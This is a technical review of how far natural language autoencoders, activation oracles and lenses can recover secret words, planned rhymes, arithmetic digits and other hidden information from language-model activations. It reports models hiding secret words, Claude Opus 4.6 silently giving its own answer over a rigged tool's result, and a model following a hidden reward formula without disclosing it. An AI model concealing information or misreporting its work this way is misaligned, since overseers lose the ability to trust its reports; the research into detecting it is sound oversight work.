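The reconstruction reward also depends heavily on the paragraph about the current token. In an informal test on the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, a researcher deleted parts of its three-paragraph explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Deleting the first two paragraphs hardly increased the error, while deleting only the last, which describes the current token, increased it far more. Replacing a paragraph with one from an unrelated explanation consistently led to a larger error than deleting it.

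This test may exaggerate the difference. The reconstructor was never trained on explanations without their usual ending, so some of the extra error could come from the unfamiliar format. Another experiment avoids this problem by training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on only the last paragraph of each of Claude's summaries. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for an NLA trained on the whole summaries, even though it trained for only 540 steps and full runs in the same series took about 780.

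The first two paragraphs, which contain most of the description of the document, therefore add little to the reward. The FVE of 0.67 may not come from the current token alone, because the last paragraph often also quotes the phrase leading up to that token and guesses what comes next. The verbalizer can also move other information into the last paragraph during reinforcement learning.

How much the current token helps also depends on which token it is. In the Gemma-3-12B data, activations at whole words were the easiest to reconstruct, and those at spaces and punctuation marks were the hardest. A word like "rhythmic" narrows down what the passage is about, but a space can occur in any passage.

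### Word fragments

The published remark that "Jos[eon Dynasty]" needs completing comes from the warm-start summary that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude write, not from an NLA. It therefore gives no evidence that the verbalizer can recover the word fragment "Jos" from a vector.

A verbalizer could still plausibly succeed at "Jos", where the fragment is the current token and probes recover it much better than at the end of a name. It could probably add "eon" too. The activation at "Jos" can contain "eon" only as a prediction, but the prediction is easy because, according to Claude's summary, the full title appears twice earlier in the passage.

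At "eon", the last token of "Joseon", the model has probably joined the fragments. An explanation might then name "Joseon" without showing that the current token is only "eon", so it would get the token wrong even though it had the right word. With a rare name such as "Grizzell", the explanation may get only the last fragment right. All of this is a guess based on probe results, since there don't seem to be any published scores for explanations at fragments alone.

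### The next token and a planned rhyme

The last paragraph of an explanation usually also contains guesses about the next token. In an example from *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026), the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B explains the activation at the word "and" in a film review. The explanation quotes "provide a mix of smiles and", then suggests "tears" as the next word.

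A good guess of this kind is weak evidence about the activation, because "tears" is easy to guess from "a mix of smiles and". The verbalizer is a language model, so once it has written that phrase, it can guess the next word from the phrase alone.

An explanation can also contain a word that the model plans to write several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, using the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model follows with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They ran the NLA on the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The explanation mentioned "rabbit" many times, as well as "habit", which also rhymes with "grab it".

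The explanation also mentioned a carrot being grabbed, and a verbalizer could get from there to a rabbit without any plan in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the model uses this part of the vector. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They then ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference:

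Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

They added this difference to the model's activation h at the line break, scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", which were about equally frequent. But the change worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

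The experiment shows that the difference between the two explanations translates into a direction that affects which word the model writes. It is weaker evidence about planning, because neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it". As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the edit may simply have made the model more likely to write those words. They also tried replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse". On Haiku 3.5, the NLA explained activations from the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

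The explanation also wrongly described "rabbit" as the final token before the line break; the line ends with "grab it". Someone reading the explanation without the poem would conclude that the model had just read "rabbit", not that it was about to write it.

### A concealed word

A word that can't be guessed from the text is a better test. For this, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to play the game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never says it. A reader then gets the model's activations on a text that doesn't contain the word.

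Torrielli and colleagues used the four released NLAs on twelve such models, which were versions of the four original models with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They didn't retrain the NLAs. They generated an explanation at every token position and counted how often it contained the secret word. The table gives the results in percent:

| Original model | All positions | "Moon" | "Ship" | "Snow" | Identical text, own word | Identical text, another version's word |
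|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 26.2 | 15.0 | 18.6 | 12.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8 | 26.3 | 19.4 | 34.3 | 25.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3 | 16.2 | 10.0 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 0.3 |

The last two columns test for text inversion. They cover only the user's message and the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the turns of a conversation), which are the same for all three versions of a model. The NLA named the version's own secret word in 12% to 25% of cases and one of the other two words in less than 3%, whereas an NLA that only recovered the nearby text would give the same answer for each version. The secret word appeared in only 3 of the 384 conversations.

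One example uses three versions of a prompt that asks "What is the secret word in this text?", each with a different secret word. At the same token, the NLA for Gemma-3-12B described trivia about the moon for one version, word associations for "ship" for another, and vocabulary about snow and ice for the third. The prompt contained no such material, so the explanations were right about the word but wrong about the document, which is the opposite of the usual pattern.

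The word is already in the activations while the model reads the question. Explanations of Llama-3.3-70B's activations named it at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 24% and 28%.

Success is concentrated at certain positions. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple ranking that uses only a token's place in the conversation, and used it to choose one position per conversation. A judge found that the explanation there named or hinted at the secret in 96% of the conversations for Llama-3.3-70B, and in 33% to 54% for the other models. So despite Llama's low average, there is at least one kind of position where its NLA almost always succeeds.

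Part of Llama's low average may come from using an NLA on a model it wasn't trained for. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured reconstruction on 20 Taboo versions of each of the same four models. On prompts related to the game, the FVE fell by an average of 0.31 for Llama but by less than 0.05 for the Gemma models. This mismatch between NLA and model can't be the whole explanation, because the FVE rose for Qwen, yet Qwen's NLA named the secret word less often than the Gemma NLAs did.

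### Subtracting the original model

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tried to isolate the secret word by subtracting one activation from another:

Δ = activation of the fine-tuned model − activation of the original model

Both models read the same text, so the subtraction should remove much of what the text contributes and leave what the fine-tuning added. The prompts were neutral and unrelated to the secret. The researchers sampled four explanations of each difference and counted a success if any contained the word.

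The best positions came before the user's message. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, they were template markers around the system prompt. For Gemma-3-12B, the best position was the "a" in "You are a helpful assistant", so a difference taken at "a" can yield the word "moon". Positions within the user's message had lower success rates, mostly below 30%.

The difference at positions before the user's message is the same for every prompt, because later text can't affect earlier positions. For each fine-tuned model, the NLA therefore succeeds on either nearly every prompt or almost none. The NLAs also often mentioned "book", and less often "song", for models that were hiding something else, which inflated the success rates for those two words.

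When an NLA fails to name the word, the difference may still contain it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave two NLAs further reinforcement learning with a bonus for explanations that contained the secret word. They trained on models with six secret words and tested on models with seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of explanations that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while mentions of other models' words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and the NLA still failed to find words it had almost never found before.

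### Asking an oracle for the secret

Researchers can ask an activation oracle directly for a model's secret word. Karvonen and colleagues trained one only on activations from the original Gemma-2-9B-IT, then tested it on 20 Taboo versions of that model. It gave the correct word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals, which used the logit lens.

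The oracle received the activations from every token of the prompt, but Karvonen and colleagues note that giving it the activations from just one token can work better, which fits the finding that some positions are much more informative than others. They also mention a concern that, in tests like these, narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually obvious traces in the activations. To reduce this risk, they used models whose fine-tuning data was 90% ordinary chat.

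The 21% isn't comparable with the 14% to 27% for the NLAs, because the models, words and success criteria were different. The oracle had to give the word as its answer, whereas an NLA succeeded if the word appeared anywhere in its explanation. But the oracle also had an advantage, because its question specified what to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted mention is stronger evidence, because a direct question gives an oracle something to guess from. An oracle asked about a secret word will probably answer with a word even if it finds none in the activation.

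### Analogies

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested whether NLAs can read a word from a vector that no text produced. They used the old trick of solving word analogies by arithmetic. "Man is to king as woman is to queen" becomes

h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

where h is the activation at each word. They computed about 30,000 such vectors from a standard set of analogies, which includes capitals, currencies and verb forms. A success required the exact word, so "dancer" didn't count as "dance".

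At the word's position, the NLAs for the four models named the target ("queen" in this example) in 80% to 87% of their explanations. They named the two added words less often and almost never named the subtracted one. The verbalizers evidently respond to the sign of each term and don't just list the words in the sum.

The target could still have come from one of the added words, because a verbalizer that detects "woman" might produce "queen" by association. To test this, the researchers ran the NLAs on the activation for "woman" alone. In the analogies where this never produced the target, the combined vector still produced it 77% to 82% of the time. This control doesn't rule out that the verbalizer detects both "king" and "woman" and infers "queen" from them. Either way, single words can be recovered well after the arithmetic, though the conditions are easy because the words are common,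 the prompts are short, and the activation comes from the word itself.

Results were less consistent at later positions. None of the NLAs named the target at the token that gives the speaker's role. At the line break after that token, only the NLA for Llama-3.3-70B named the target reliably (87%).

### Words that the model is ready to say

Planned rhymes and secret words may come through because models store them in a form close to the words they would output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to find directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say particular words, now or later.

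Instead of skipping the remaining layers, the J-lens replaces them with an estimate of their average effect. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each number in an output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute the effect of small changes in a middle-layer activation on the final-layer vectors at the same position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix J per layer. The score for each token is then

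lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where W is the unembedding matrix, norm is the model's final normalization and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from whatever the activation happens to do in one context.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the J-lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the count progressed, though neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers and shows the next token in the last few, so words held ready appear mainly in the layers between. The NLAs for the Claude models read a layer two-thirds of the way up, which is probably within this range.

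Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction, but only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues call the vectors that can be built from a few of them the J-space. Most of what a model represents lies outside the J-space. A model can still write fluently and parse its input when its J-space is suppressed, but it struggles with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the J-space to the small part of the brain's activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning.

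This suggests why "moon" is easier to recover than a quotation. A secret word can be a single strong direction that already makes the model more likely to say it, and the verbalizer starts as a copy of that model. A ten-word quotation would need many directions at once, and only a few are active in the J-space. It would also need a record of word order, which a sum of directions doesn't contain. But the J-space is only part of the activation, and a quotation could be stored elsewhere in a form that's harder to put into words.

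### From "black" to "black hole"

The J-lens can only return single tokens, but many names and concepts span several. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model needs the concept of a black hole before it can answer "event horizon". At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens ranks "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee".

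Their method, Concept Lens, first has the model complete highly ranked tokens from the lens, with the original sentence as context, to produce candidates such as "black hole". It then derives a vector for each candidate and compares it with the original activation. To get this vector, it asks the model to remember the candidate and takes activations from the unrelated sentence that follows, "The capital of France is Paris."

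Gong and colleagues checked these vectors on 500 common words split in two, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector matched the direction for the intact word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% for the first fragment alone or an average of both. A model can evidently keep a whole word available for several tokens when prompted to.

The researchers then tested the full method on five models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, using 2,400 sentences that hint at a phrase without naming it. When the method started from the J-lens, the right phrase was among the top ten results in at least one of the middle layers for 36.6% of the sentences. With another token-level lens, this rose to 54.5%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of the sentences, depending on the model and lens.

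So the activation is much more useful for confirming a phrase than for finding it. The same was true of SipIt, which also works by checking candidates.

Much of the wording also comes from outside the activation. Given the sentence and the correct first token, the models completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time, because "black hole" is a familiar phrase and the sentence makes it likely. A rare surname or an arbitrary number has no familiar completion.

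## Digits in arithmetic, and knowledge the reader supplies

A verbalizer can't guess an arbitrary number from a familiar phrase, but it can often calculate one. If it finds 7 and 24 in an activation, it could multiply them itself and write "168" in its explanation, even if the target model hadn't finished the calculation at that layer. A correct number can therefore come from the text, the target model's calculation or the verbalizer's own. The target model's mistakes help to distinguish these sources, because a verbalizer that does its own arithmetic is unlikely to repeat them.

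### Multiplication in Qwen2.5-7B

One researcher used the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to find out how the model multiplies. Qwen writes each digit of a product as a separate token, and the NLA reads layer 20 of its 28 layers. Asked for 7 × 24, Qwen correctly answers 168. The researcher took the activation from which Qwen produces each digit and looked at the explanations:

| Digit Qwen is about to write | Problem in the explanation | Where the digit appears |
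|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 × 12 = 108 | First digit |
| 6 | 2 × 8 = 16 | Second digit |
| 8 | 12 × 14 = 168 | Third digit |

Each explanation names a substitute problem whose result has the right digit in the right place. Over all the problems tested, this digit matched the one Qwen wrote in 90.5% of cases, compared with 15% when the researcher shuffled the pairs. (The shuffled rate is above 10% because some digits are more common than others in products.)

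The explanations clearly carry information about the next digit, but they don't show that Qwen uses 9 × 12 to compute 7 × 24. Across the problems tested, the explanations rarely gave the correct product for the substitute problem, so the verbalizer seems to make up an equation to fit a digit that it has some evidence for.

It is unclear whether the activation contains the digit itself. The logit lens gives the right digit a very low probability at layer 20, but a linear probe trained on the same layer picks it 50.8% of the time and has it among its top three 90% of the time. The researcher concluded that the verbalizer must be doing some of the arithmetic, though it may only have to choose among a few candidates. This is plausible, but the activation could also contain the digit in a form that a linear probe can't decode well.

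Even the 50.8% may overstate how much of the multiplication Qwen has done. The probe was about as confident at layer 5, where Qwen has probably not done much of it. Some digits are easy to guess from the numbers in the question. The last digit of 7 × 24 depends only on the 7 and the 4, and the first digit follows from the rough size of the product. A probe or a verbalizer could guess these digits this way as soon as attention has brought the two numbers to the position.

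Joshua Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers who worked on the NLA paper, tested at which layer the answer takes effect. He recorded activations on many prompts like "For example 7x24=168", then overwrote the vectors at the equals sign and the first digits of the answer with averages of the recorded activations for a different answer. At layer 20, the model hardly ever switched to the new answer. The switch became more likely from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24.

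So the layers after layer 20 can still compute the answer, presumably from the numbers in the question. The NLA reads a vector from the middle of the calculation, and some of its 90.5% probably comes from the verbalizer predicting the result itself.

Qwen's mistakes limit how much of the arithmetic the verbalizer can be doing itself. Qwen wrote a wrong digit in 137 cases, mostly on harder products. The explanation pointed to Qwen's wrong digit in 88 of them (64%) and to the correct digit in only one (0.7%). Shuffled explanations would have pointed to the correct digit in about 11 cases (8%). A verbalizer that multiplied accurately would have pointed to the correct digit far more often.

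This is the best evidence in the study that the explanations follow Qwen's calculation, but it has two weaknesses. The verbalizer started as a copy of Qwen, so it could make the same mistakes when doing the same arithmetic. The 137 cases also include digits that come after a wrong digit, where the text already contains part of the error.

The result also gives reason to doubt that the explanations can be used to catch errors. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues' probes recovered the correct first digit of a sum even when the model wrote a different one. If Qwen's activations also contain the correct digit, the explanations don't reveal it.

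Finally, the researcher edited the explanations, for instance by changing every 6 to a 7. The reconstructor turned the edited text into an activation, which replaced the original one. Qwen wrote the intended digit only about 5% of the time, below the 10% expected from choosing a digit at random. Adding the difference between the edited and original reconstructions, as in the test with the rabbit and the mouse, usually made Qwen's output become incoherent before it produced the intended digit.

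The failed edits are weak evidence about whether the explanations name the right digit, because Batson's patches, which used real activations, also had almost no effect at layer 20. The failed edits mean only that nobody has shown Qwen uses that digit at this layer.

### Final answers in word problems

Another experiment with the same NLA used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Qwen wrote out its steps, then the marker "####" and the final answer. The explanations rarely contained the final answer at the last token of the question, but they contained it more often at tokens closer to the end. At "####" and at the answer itself, they contained it significantly more often when Qwen had solved the problem correctly.

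However, the answer is usually already in the text by the time the model writes "####". For example, in a problem about bolts of fabric from the experiment's published data, *NLA thought Anchors*, the reference solution adds 2 and 1 to get 3 just before giving "#### 3". Attention only has to carry the 3 forward a few tokens, and at the answer itself the 3 is the current token. Copying can therefore explain why the answer appears more often near the end. The last token of the question is a much better place to test whether explanations contain the results of hidden calculation, and they did poorly there.

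Explanations contain the answer less often when Qwen is wrong. This is harder to explain by copying, since a wrong answer is in the text too. Activations from wrong solutions were also about 30% harder to reconstruct, and only those activations produced garbled explanations. Problems that Qwen gets wrong are probably harder and may have longer texts or larger numbers, so the errors themselves may not cause these differences.

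In one test on competition problems, Gemma-3-27B had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. One problem was to find the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). The explanation of the activation just before the model's answer contained the slope formula, the fraction 14/7 and the correct result, 2. The fraction isn't in the question, so the explanation can't have copied it. But a verbalizer that recovers the question and guesses the answer could fill in the obvious step between them.

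A second problem from the same test shows how hard this is to rule out. It asks for the smallest positive n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, which gives 65 and 63, but Gemma answered 561. Its explanation mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes. The smallest is 561, so this appears to explain the mistake.

The researchers then gave an ordinary copy of Gemma only the problem and the answer 561, not the activation, and asked it to write explanations in the same style. It mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts. Editing the original explanation and adding the resulting difference to the activation corrected Gemma's answer. But across 65 problems that seemed suitable for such edits, a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and an edit from another problem, chosen at random, corrected 10. This suggests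 that disturbing the activation matters more than the edit's content.

### A rigged tool and a repeated wrong answer

A number that contradicts the text can't have been copied from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which a user gives Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asks it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

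The NLA's explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and later looked back at its own result instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers think Opus noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

An explanation containing "491" is ambiguous on its own, because the verbalizer could easily solve such a problem itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanation with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each component of a sparse autoencoder contributes to a particular output. A component for numbers ending in 91 was active across the original problem, before the tool returned anything, and a component for numbers ending in 92 was active at the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the one for 91 had the stronger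 effect.

Components of a sparse autoencoder can't do a sum the way a language model can, so this is good evidence that Opus had the number itself. But it confirms only the last two digits, because a component for "ends in 91" would fit 591 just as well. A code that repeats every 100, like the circular codes described earlier, would do the same.

In another case, Opus kept answering 48 to a problem even though its written calculations kept giving 24. Anthropic discusses this behavior in the model welfare chapter of the Opus 4.6 system card, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it answer thrashing. They suspected that Opus had memorized the problem from training data that gave the wrong answer, and they used the NLA to investigate.

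A verbalizer that solved the problem itself would get 24, so if "48" appeared in the explanations before Opus first wrote it, it would have to come from somewhere else. It could come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own memory, since a verbalizer that starts as a copy of Opus may have memorized the same wrong answer. Once Opus has written both numbers, either number in an explanation could come from the text.

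### The word "carry" before the digit

Addition has intermediate results that a reader might report instead of the final one. In 47 + 38, the units add up to 15, so we write 5 and carry 1, and the tens add up to 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. A model that omits the carry writes 75 instead of 85. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses carries to interpret errors. If a model adds each column correctly, a digit that is one too low suggests an omitted carry, and a digit that is one too high suggests a carry added where there should be none.

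*Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) uses linear probes and the logit lens to find the order in which the parts of an addition problem appear in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. Early layers encode the layout of the problem. Column sums and carries become readable in the middle layers, and the full result becomes readable only in deeper layers. A reader applied to a middle layer may therefore find the parts of a sum but not the total.

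In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) looked at carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct as it processed written-out additions. One step was "8+1 (carry) = 9". Dalton applied the J-lens at layer 23, at the position just before the 1. The five most likely tokens were all variants of "carry", and the top one had a probability of 0.074. The digit 1 ranked 82nd, with a probability of 0.00056. At the position just before the result, 9 ranked first, with a probability of 0.848.

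In this extreme example, the lens showed the role of the next number before it showed the number itself. Over the 30 carries that Dalton examined, however, the median rank of the correct digit was 2. These ranks come from decoding the vector with the output matrix of the base model, on which the lens had been fitted. With the fine-tuned model's own output matrix, the median rank was 49,591.

Just before the result in "6+8+1=15", the J-lens gave 14 a probability of 0.030 and 15 a probability of 0.012. 14 is the sum of 6 and 8 without the carry. The J-lens only multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and cannot add numbers itself, so the 14 very likely comes from the activation. Someone comparing it with the text would mark it as an error, although it may be a correct reading of an unfinished sum.

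Dalton's probes recovered carries well, but changing the carry in the activation rarely changed the answer as expected. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap produced the predicted answer in 8 of 64 test pairs (12.5%). Copying whole activations from a problem with the opposite carry never produced it.

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) found the same gap for a number that the text never states. One problem starts with 30 stickers, adds 30 and takes away 13, so the answer is 47 and the unstated number is the intermediate total, 60. The model, which runs the same layers several times in a loop, had more information about this total in its activations than copies of the input numbers could explain.

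Replacing the part of the activation that encodes the answer changed the written digit as intended in 90% of pairs. Replacing the part that encodes the intermediate total did so in 1.7%, a lower rate than for the difference of the first two numbers, which isn't needed to solve the problem. An explanation that mentioned 60 would be right about the activation, but a reader who concluded that the model used 60 to reach 47 would probably be wrong.

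### Reading the text or reading the model

The same doubt applies to names and facts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if one can get it from a model's internal states but not by giving the model text and observing its answers. A description of the input isn't privileged, because anyone studying the model already has the input.

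Li and colleagues started with a test that earlier work had used to show that readers succeed. For example, the target model processes a text about the United States, and the reader must name the currency. They compared two readers, Patchscopes and a model fine-tuned on LatentQA, with an ordinary copy of the model that received the text but no activations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned reader and the ordinary copy both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. For Ministral-8B, the ordinary copy did best. A good score on this test therefore doesn't require access to the target's knowledge.

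They also had a separate model reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15, and an ordinary Llama then answered from the reconstruction alone. With activations from all tokens, this method came close to the fine-tuned reader on most of the six question types. On currencies, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.79 for the reader. A reader could also be working in two steps internally, first recovering "United States" from the activations and then using its own knowledge to answer "dollar".

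To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and trained the target model on their biographies, which included a home country and favorite foods, drinks, sports, music and games. In one version, the details fit what one might guess from the name. In a second version, the researchers shuffled them, and in a third they made up both the names and the details. The table gives the accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six details:

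| Invented people | Fine-tuned reader | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details fit the name | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Details shuffled | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Names and details made up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made up, reader also trained on them | 0.24 | 0.35 | – |
| Made up, only the reader trained on them | 0.27 | 0.37 | – |

The readers did best when they could guess the details from the name. When the details were shuffled, their answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. They failed completely on made-up details, although the target model had learned them.

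In the last two rows, the readers scored about as well when the target model had never seen the made-up people as when it knew them, so these scores can't measure what the target knows. A reader may not even need to recognize the person to get these scores, because each detail had at most ten possible values in this version, and a reader that has learned the list will sometimes guess right. Patchscopes also gets many attempts, because a correct answer in any of its outputs counts.

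Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters and no NLAs, and most of their tests were questions with short answers. Within these limits, their results suggest that rare names are hard to recover, because a reader that relies on its own knowledge cannot identify something new that only the target has learned.

### Two confounds in activation oracles

An activation oracle can restate nearby text (the text inversion described earlier) or answer from its own weights without using the activation. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested the released oracles for Qwen3 with both problems in mind, using three tasks designed so that restating nearby text wouldn't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

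The arithmetic task is the closest to the Qwen2.5 multiplication study. Qwen3 had to answer a problem without written reasoning, and the oracle had to predict the answer from Qwen3's activations. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. Unlike the NLA, the oracle showed no sign of calculating or of reading a calculation. The two results are hard to compare, though, because the oracle's activations came from halfway through the model's layers, before Qwen3 had written any of the answer, while many of the NLA's came from positions where Qwen2.5 had already written part of it.

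In another task, the target model worked on a problem that was either complete or lacked a key piece of information, such as the length of a swimming pool. The oracle received activations from neutral phrases that occurred in both cases, like "That means we only need to". Its answers should have differed between the two cases if it detected the target's difficulty, but they were the same for 53 of 54 phrases, and the oracle never identified what was missing.

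The oracles did better at explaining why a model changes course mid-reasoning. About 10% of their answers were correct and specific, and 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. But a follow-up experiment suggested that even these answers depend on nearby words. In one example, the target model checked that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity. The researchers rewrote the reasoning to check the last digit instead, but kept the tokens that supplied the activations the same. The oracle's answer correctly changed to the last digit, but the phrase "units digit" came directly before those tokens. Whenever the oracle's answer changed correctly, it repeated a keyword from just before the tokens that supplied the activations.

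To test for the second confound, the researchers asked the oracle the same questions about topics that Qwen3 censors, such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but gave it no activations. The oracle still revealed the censored facts, sometimes more readily than with activations. It had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it knew the same facts, and the fine-tuning seems to have loosened the censorship. Without this control, its answers would have appeared to come from the target's activations.

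The researchers recommend that every evaluation of an oracle include this control, along with tasks that text inversion can't solve. They also think the limitations can probably be fixed. The oracles did extract some information from the activations. When predicting the previous token of written reasoning, they scored 45%, compared with 19.5% for a language model given only the text of the same segment.

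### The case for the readers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbalizer could in principle draw conclusions that go beyond the activation, but they argue that NLAs are less prone to this than oracles. An NLA's verbalizer receives only one activation, without a question or the text, so it has less to infer from.

This argument works better for some content than others. A reader would have to combine clues from a long conversation to infer that a model suspects it is being tested, and a single activation may not hold them all. But the reader needs only two small numbers to infer a digit of 7 × 24, and the multiplication study gives good reason to think that one activation can hold enough information about them.

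Causal tests are a stronger defense when the edit doesn't contain the expected output. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's explanations and added the resulting difference to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random change of the same kind.

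The edit didn't name any odd number, so it can't have worked simply by making a particular word more likely, as may have happened with "mouse". However, Opus's preference for even numbers depends on small details of the prompt and doesn't seem to occur at all through Anthropic's public interface.

The secret words in the Taboo experiments are the best answer to Li and colleagues. The NLAs were trained on the original models, so their training couldn't have revealed which word each version was hiding. On identical text, they still named the right word far more often than the others, so the information was privileged in Li and colleagues' sense. But every verbalizer has seen the secret word "moon" in training, unlike the made-up names on which the readers in Li and colleagues' study scored zero.

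In one apparent success with a more specific name, the NLA may have supplied the name from its own knowledge. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The NLA for this version sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the question was a general one about hidden goals. The documents weren't in the NLA's training data, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had started the NLA from the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. An NLA trained from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a fairer test of whether the name can be read from the activations.

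## Why a wrong detail can survive reconstruction training

A verbalizer that fills gaps from its own knowledge will often fill them wrongly. Reinforcement learning ought to discourage this. If a passage has 1519 and the explanation has 1520, the reconstruction should be less accurate and the reward lower. Yet most specific claims in the explanations of finished NLAs are still unsupported. Four causes seem likely, and several may apply to the same detail:

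- The detail is absent. The activation at that position holds no usable trace of the year, so the verbalizer can only guess.
- The detail occupies little variance. The activation holds the year, but a different year would move the vector so little that the reward barely changes.
- The verbalizer can't read the detail. The year makes a clear difference to the vector, but the verbalizer hasn't learned to turn that difference into the right digits.
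- The reconstructor uses false details as cues. If the verbalizer regularly writes "1520" for a certain kind of passage, the reconstructor can learn which activations go with "1520". Correcting the year would then make the reconstruction worse.

Three tests would help to tell these causes apart. If only one cause applied, one would expect these results:

| Cause | Another decoder looks for the detail in the same activation | The reconstructor receives the true detail | The reconstructor receives a different false detail |
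|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Fails | No gain | No loss |
| Little variance | Succeeds | Tiny gain | Tiny loss at most |
| Verbalizer can't read it | Succeeds | Clear gain | No loss on average |
| False details as cues | Succeeds or fails | No gain, perhaps a loss | Clear loss |

Giving the reconstructor the true detail is a fair test only if the reconstructor was trained on accurate descriptions. If the years in its training descriptions were all guesses, it may have learned to ignore years.

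### What a correct digit is worth

A correct digit can add little to the reward, as an idealised calculation shows. Suppose all ten digits are equally common, one digit of a number accounts for a share p of the variance in the activations, and the reconstructor gets everything else right.

Suppose also that the digits lie on a circle, as Levy and Geva found. If the explanation leaves the digit out, the best the reconstructor can do is choose the centre of the circle. The centre is one radius away from every digit, and the squared radius is the digit's share of the variance, so the omission costs p. If the explanation gives a digit that is k places off and the reconstructor takes it at face value, the cost is

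p · (2 − 2 cos(36° · k))

| Digit in the explanation | Cost | Loss of FVE if p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 |
| None | p | 0.010 |
| One place off | 0.38p | 0.004 |
| Two places off | 1.38p | 0.014 |
| Five places off | 4p | 0.040 |
| Chosen at random | 2p on average | 0.020 |

The 1% is only an example. Whatever the true share is, training penalizes a wrong digit that is close to the right one less than a missing digit. For a passage about 1519, "1518" would score higher than "151-something", and so would "1510", because 0 is next to 9 on the circle.

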